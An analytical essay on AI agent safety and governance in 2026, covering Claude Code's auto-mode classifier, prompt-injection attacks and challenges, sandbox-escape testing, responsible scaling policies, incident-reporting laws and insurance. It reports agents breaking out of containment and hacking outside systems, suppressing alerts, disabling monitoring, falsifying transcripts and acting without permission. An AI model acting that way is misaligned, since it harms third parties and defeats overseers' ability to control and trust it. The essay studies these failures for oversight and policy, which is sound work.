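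Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and it is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. Other software scans incoming text for signs of prompt injection. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review important changes to live systems.

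It also published its reasons for thinking the new default safer:

| What Anthropic or its contractors measured | Comparison | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught in a study of 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% by the testers | 89% |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for | 6.3% with manual approval | 2.4% |
| Prompt injection attempts that succeeded | 0.09% with no permission checks | 0 of 720 |

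The first row is strong evidence that manual approval was a poor barrier. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Adding manual approval to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers may have been more careless than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose. But auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers let through 86%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for users to be worse off.

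The third row is weaker evidence. Prompt injection rarely worked on these models even without permission checks, so the result is little help in judging what auto mode adds. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repeats of a scenario usually end the same way, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attacks had also been optimized against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could tailor them to the current one.

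In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that has broad access from the start because it connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Google said that each task would run on its own temporary virtual machine, that a gateway would check outgoing traffic for sensitive data, and that the agent would never see the user's passwords. David C recommends these kinds of limits outside the model. Willison still called the product a possible candidate for the disaster he expects, because so many people will trust it with sensitive data.

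### Was there a standard to drift from?

Normalization of deviance requires a standard that people once applied and then relaxed in steps. Before Challenger, the standard was that hot gas must not reach the O-rings. It is harder to identify such a standard for AI agents.

Security engineers have long had a rule that a system should never execute outside data as an instruction. Products built on language models could not meet this rule when they went on sale. Their makers accepted a documented weakness from the start instead of drifting away from the rule. This was more like NASA signing a waiver for the booster joint in 1983 than NASA tolerating deeper and deeper erosion.

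David C recommends a newer rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's accounts than the stranger has. The rule is clear, but organizations that never adopted it can't have drifted from it. An assistant that reads incoming mail and acts on it with its owner's full privileges breaks the rule by design.

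The decline of human approval is the best candidate for normalization of deviance, because Claude Code started with that safeguard and users then relaxed it. They approved 97% of requests, and by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

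When Anthropic replaced manual approval with auto mode, it set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This resembles the shifting baseline in Vaughan's cycle, because a user who reads every command is a much stricter standard than one who clicks through.

However, users may never have met the stricter standard. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also measured how well the old safeguard worked and replaced it, which NASA did not do for the booster joint before 1986. Rehberger's description therefore fits the users who switched off the checks better than Anthropic's decision to change the default. For prompt injection, he and Willison would prefer to compare auto mode with a sandbox that strictly limits which files and websites an agent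 can reach.

### Attackers adapt

Prompt injection differs from the O-ring problem because an attacker can study a defence and choose the method most likely to defeat it. In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to run harmful code hidden in a download. In a few runs the agent noticed and tried to stop the code, but auto mode's own safeguards blocked the command.

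Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent had not obeyed a hidden instruction. The attack is therefore consistent with the result of 0 in 720, but it shows that a system can score well against one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another.

Defenders can adapt too. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the developers' training was making such attacks much harder, but he still would not rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

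Attackers may also have had little reason to try prompt injection. The cyber insurer Resilience reported in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* that 85.3% of its losses in the first half of the year came from a person believing a fraudulent voice, message or request. While people remain easy to deceive, criminals have less need to deceive their software. If so, the lack of a major attack is weak evidence that the agents would resist one.

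David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. By his account, experts described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of them had defences. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. This history fits Willison's worry that only a disaster will bring change, although OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their products without waiting for one.

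### An accepted risk, if someone can price it

A company that limits what its agent can do, monitors it and insures against the remaining risk is not ignoring a warning. Engineers routinely accept known risks, and a company may reasonably decide that an agent's benefits are worth an occasional loss. David C treats prompt injection as a risk to manage because nobody can remove it. NASA's mistake was to accept foam loss without understanding it, but the cause of prompt injection is well understood.

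Loss data so far support this view. Resilience recorded no losses in the first half of 2026 from prompt injection, misuse of AI agents or other attacks specific to AI. It called the first reported break-ins by autonomous AI "important warning shots" but argued that they distort the picture of the risk organizations face today.

The insured companies had average revenue of about $2 billion a year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026), so the data are weak evidence about individuals and small software firms. The data also stop in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Resilience itself expects the lack of such claims to end. In Allianz's *AI Risk*, Michael Daum, who heads the insurer's work on AI claims, says AI is probably involved in many losses where nobody can prove it. Allianz adds that losses usually lag behind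 a technology's adoption. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses, a much broader category than prompt injection.

It is also unclear how much of the risk is insured. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers have moved from policies that did not mention AI to ones that either cover it explicitly or exclude it completely. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains that cyber policies are typically written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not apply if a company's own agent deletes its records using valid credentials.

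The largest difficulty for insurers is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $470,000, the average size of a Resilience claim. If their losses are independent, insurers can expect about 100 claims a year, or $47 million, and set premiums accordingly. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the average is the same, but insurers face a 1% chance of paying $4.7 billion at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some insurers exclude such events, so their customers would bear those losses themselves.

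## Rules meant to make AI developers respond to incidents

Insurers can charge more for a risk, but they cannot make an AI developer stop work after a small failure. Until recently, the only rules that might do so were those frontier developers wrote for themselves. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to report some incidents, but few of the failures of 2026 clearly meet the laws' definitions.

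### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk, in September 2023. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. A model that crossed the biological weapons threshold needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. If Anthropic could not introduce them at once, it had to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the stricter security was in place.

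Capabilities, rather than incidents, triggered these steps. The thresholds did not cover hacking, so an agent that broke into a company would not by itself have obliged Anthropic to pause. The closest thing to an incident rule was a promise to write procedures and run drills for events such as the theft of a model's weights. The governance section of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include this promise.

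Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's argument is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic therefore turned its strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and made narrower promises of its own:

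| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

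"Highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have a 24% chance of getting it about all four (0.7^4).

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, not only in these cases. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it has strongly considered doing so.

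Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional pledge if it had meant one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old rule as a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think such commitments are worthless.

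Both sides have a point. In version 2.2, the sentence that promises to restrict deployment and further scaling makes no exception for competitors, but the company had reserved the right to rewrite the whole document. The promise therefore gave outsiders little protection, because the company could withdraw it just before it became hard to keep.

Version 3.0 also added duties that could expose small failures. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must include noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what it had described. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. Such a search might have found the breaches in its hacking tests much earlier, but in February the search was only planned. When Anthropic began to look for the breaches in July, it stopped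 the tests, although neither version of the policy required it to.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would form a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover how to investigate misalignment incidents.

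A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous. But a weak safety case can make an organization more complacent. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had treated the work as form-filling and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing months of training without a serious escape as evidence of safety.

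OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's rules as of November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. According to OpenAI, staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, without relying on each project to have its own off switch.

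OpenAI also tests these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's attacking agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood found several more vulnerabilities. These searches are better evidence of how secure the barriers are than a month without incidents, because they involved deliberate attempts to get out. They also suggest that there are probably other routes nobody has found.

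Most of these rules cover what must happen before a model advances. The instruction to pause any activity if staff cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes comes closest to requiring OpenAI to respond to a small failure. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decides which alerts are serious, and can change the rule or its definition of a serious alert.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's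 alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

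This last restriction matters most for warnings that a company's own staff reclassify or override, because the best evidence of such decisions often comes from people who were present. Under Apollo's terms, investigators could not have published Boisjoly's account of the call before the Challenger launch unless Thiokol confirmed it or they found other proof. The four assignments also focus on models and safeguards. As OpenAI describes them, none is mainly about how managers handled earlier alerts, which METR and Redwood could not examine in August.

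OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. According to Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord may have helped, since OpenAI cited it when it let the evaluators in. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that found an audit too intrusive could leave without legal penalty.

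### What the law obliges developers to report

The new laws differ most in their deadlines. The table gives the main rules for the most capable models:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Events to report | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Broadly the same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights duties |
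| Report to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Harmless near misses | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | Generally no, although the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches |

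New York nearly adopted a broader definition than California's. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered events that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a serious failure of controls. Such events come close to the definition of a warning incident. The final text follows California's definitions more closely.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under California's law it would probably count only as deception. The law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. That favours reporting, as does METR's finding that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. However, the developer must also judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths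 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The alerts of late June, when agents had taken over a shared service and scanned a network, would have been even easier to leave unreported.

The European rules have a different gap, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market, and most of the agents in July ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

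All of these deadlines also depend on the developer noticing an incident. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed its January breach, which it found only in August or later. California's 15-day period would have started only then. A company that does not read its logs can therefore meet the deadline more easily than one that does.

### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports a failure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the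 practices he considers dangerous. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This objection is fair to the extent that a developer that searches its records and publishes the results looks worse than one that never searches. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". According to his office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times but has not answered detailed questions about them. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI had already told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

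A company can have an incentive to keep quiet about an incident even when the law requires it to report. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would have a one-in-five chance of discovering the incident if the company hid it. A company that cares only about money will keep quiet unless the fine for hiding the incident exceeds $80 million, because at that level the expected cost of hiding it, 0.2 × ($20 million + $80 million), equals the $20 million cost of disclosure. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If legal protection cut the cost of disclosure to $250,000, a $1 million fine would be just enough to remove the incentive to hide the incident.

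US aviation relies on protection from punishment to get people to report their own errors. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but gives companies no comparable protection. Full immunity would go too far because it would excuse a developer whose carelessness harmed a third party. A narrower protection could cover promptly reported incidents that harmed nobody.

Companies have other reasons to stay silent. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, and incident reports can reveal how a company trains its models. These are reasons to delay or redact a public account, but not to withhold a confidential report from a regulator.

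### Learning or drift

Developers have to revise their rules because nobody knows in advance which abilities or safeguards will matter. A changed threshold therefore does not by itself show whether a developer has learned something or is discounting a warning. NASA's engineers also believed they were learning when they accepted a little more erosion in the booster seals.

To separate learning from drift, we can ask how strongly the new evidence favours loosening the original rule:

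strength of evidence = P(evidence | the old limit was too strict) / P(evidence | the old limit was necessary)

The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the limit is unnecessary, divided by its probability if the limit is necessary. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence would have looked much the same either way, and loosening the limit is drift. Suppose that breaking a necessary limit causes disaster 2% of the time, and that breaking an unnecessary one never does. One harmless breach then gives a ratio of 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and ten in a row give only 1.22. A test that would make the system fail half the time if the limit were necessary gives a ratio of 2 for each pass, and 32 after five passes. Each new limit has to be compared with the original, because a series of small steps can each look justified when people compare only with the last one.

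Anthropic (2026) describes a rule change that the evidence only partly justified. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the results, and extended the interval to six months. This is good evidence for allowing a few days' grace, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous a model can become in three additional months. Anthropic did keep a separate trigger that required new evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training compute that also counts gains in efficiency), which limits the damage if the longer interval was a mistake.

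In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The aim is reasonable, but a company could give the same reason for a convenient change. Outsiders could test the revision by applying both the old and new definitions to every existing model. If no model changes category, the revision is probably a clarification. If a model awaiting release falls below the threshold under the new definition, someone with no stake in the release should decide whether the change is justified.

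Anthropic ended its pledge to pause because of competition and did not claim to have found the old safeguards unnecessary, so the change is not learning in this sense. It openly decided that it could not keep to its own standard alone. It still publishes the standard as a recommendation, so critics can measure how far its conduct departs from it. NASA made that comparison much harder by letting each accepted level of damage replace the last.

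### Do warnings lead to restraint?

Several writers had predicted that warning incidents would do little to slow AI development. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that no event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to treat human-level AI as imminent. A fire alarm works partly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it.

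Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, discussed how governments respond to warnings in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). After COVID-19, his main example, they did not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, imagined a developer that catches a widely used and very profitable model trying to escape its control. He expected the developer's staff to argue about whether one episode proved anything, and thought it might be hard to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

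The events of 2026 support some of this. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June, and the tests continued. Its pauses after the public incident were also short, lasting two weeks in August and 11 days in September, although its largest run stayed on hold for longer. The pauses mainly covered training, testing and internal use, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model already on sale. Anthropic delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks, but TechCrunch reported that the company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

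Still, Shlegeris's pessimism looks too strong for research models, since OpenAI did stop training them. The company also said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Anthropic had said it could no longer promise to pause in that situation. Publicity may explain much of the difference between June and September, because the June alerts were internal, but by September the company had a named victim and several official inquiries to answer.

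The incidents have also changed what developers ask governments and one another to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents to argue for industry-wide standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. In a later proposal, OpenAI suggested requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability limits.

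The proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits. Yudkowsky's forecast looks partly wrong about whether people would admit the danger, though he was writing about human-level AI. Developers still have not agreed on a signal that would oblige everyone to stop.

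Government action so far is mixed evidence for Soares's forecast. California sued less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a government. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than its AI law. All these forecasts also concerned more dangerous systems or worse disasters than those of 2026, so they could still prove right.

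### Reputation as a penalty

Research on other industries suggests that whether customers and investors desert a careless company depends on who gets hurt, so the threat of losing them may not replace rules in the way some people hope. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that US companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Pollution mostly harms people who aren't the polluter's customers, so customers have little reason to leave. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 likewise harmed outsiders, such as companies whose systems the agents entered.

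There is little financial evidence on AI developers. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were clearly not avoiding the two companies over the year. But much of that money probably arrived before OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, so the figure is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the announcement.

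Revenue would be a poor test even if both companies published it monthly. Suppose customers sign one-year contracts that expire evenly through the year, and 10% of those up for renewal leave after an incident. Only a twelfth of customers can leave in a given month, so revenue falls by about 0.8%. If demand is growing by 10% a month, total revenue rises by about 9%, and nobody would notice the loss. New model releases in the same months would make the loss even harder to detect.

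Customers also had few other developers to switch to, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed or confirmed incidents. Some buyers may have seen the break-in as proof that the models are good at hacking, which is useful to a company that wants to test its own defences. To isolate a reputational penalty, researchers would need to compare renewal rates before and after each disclosure with those of a similar developer that had no incident.

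Market pressure seems to work better when a model's faults hurt its paying customers. According to thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Altman treated withholding it as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server while doing its job well gives the developer no such commercial reason to hold it back.
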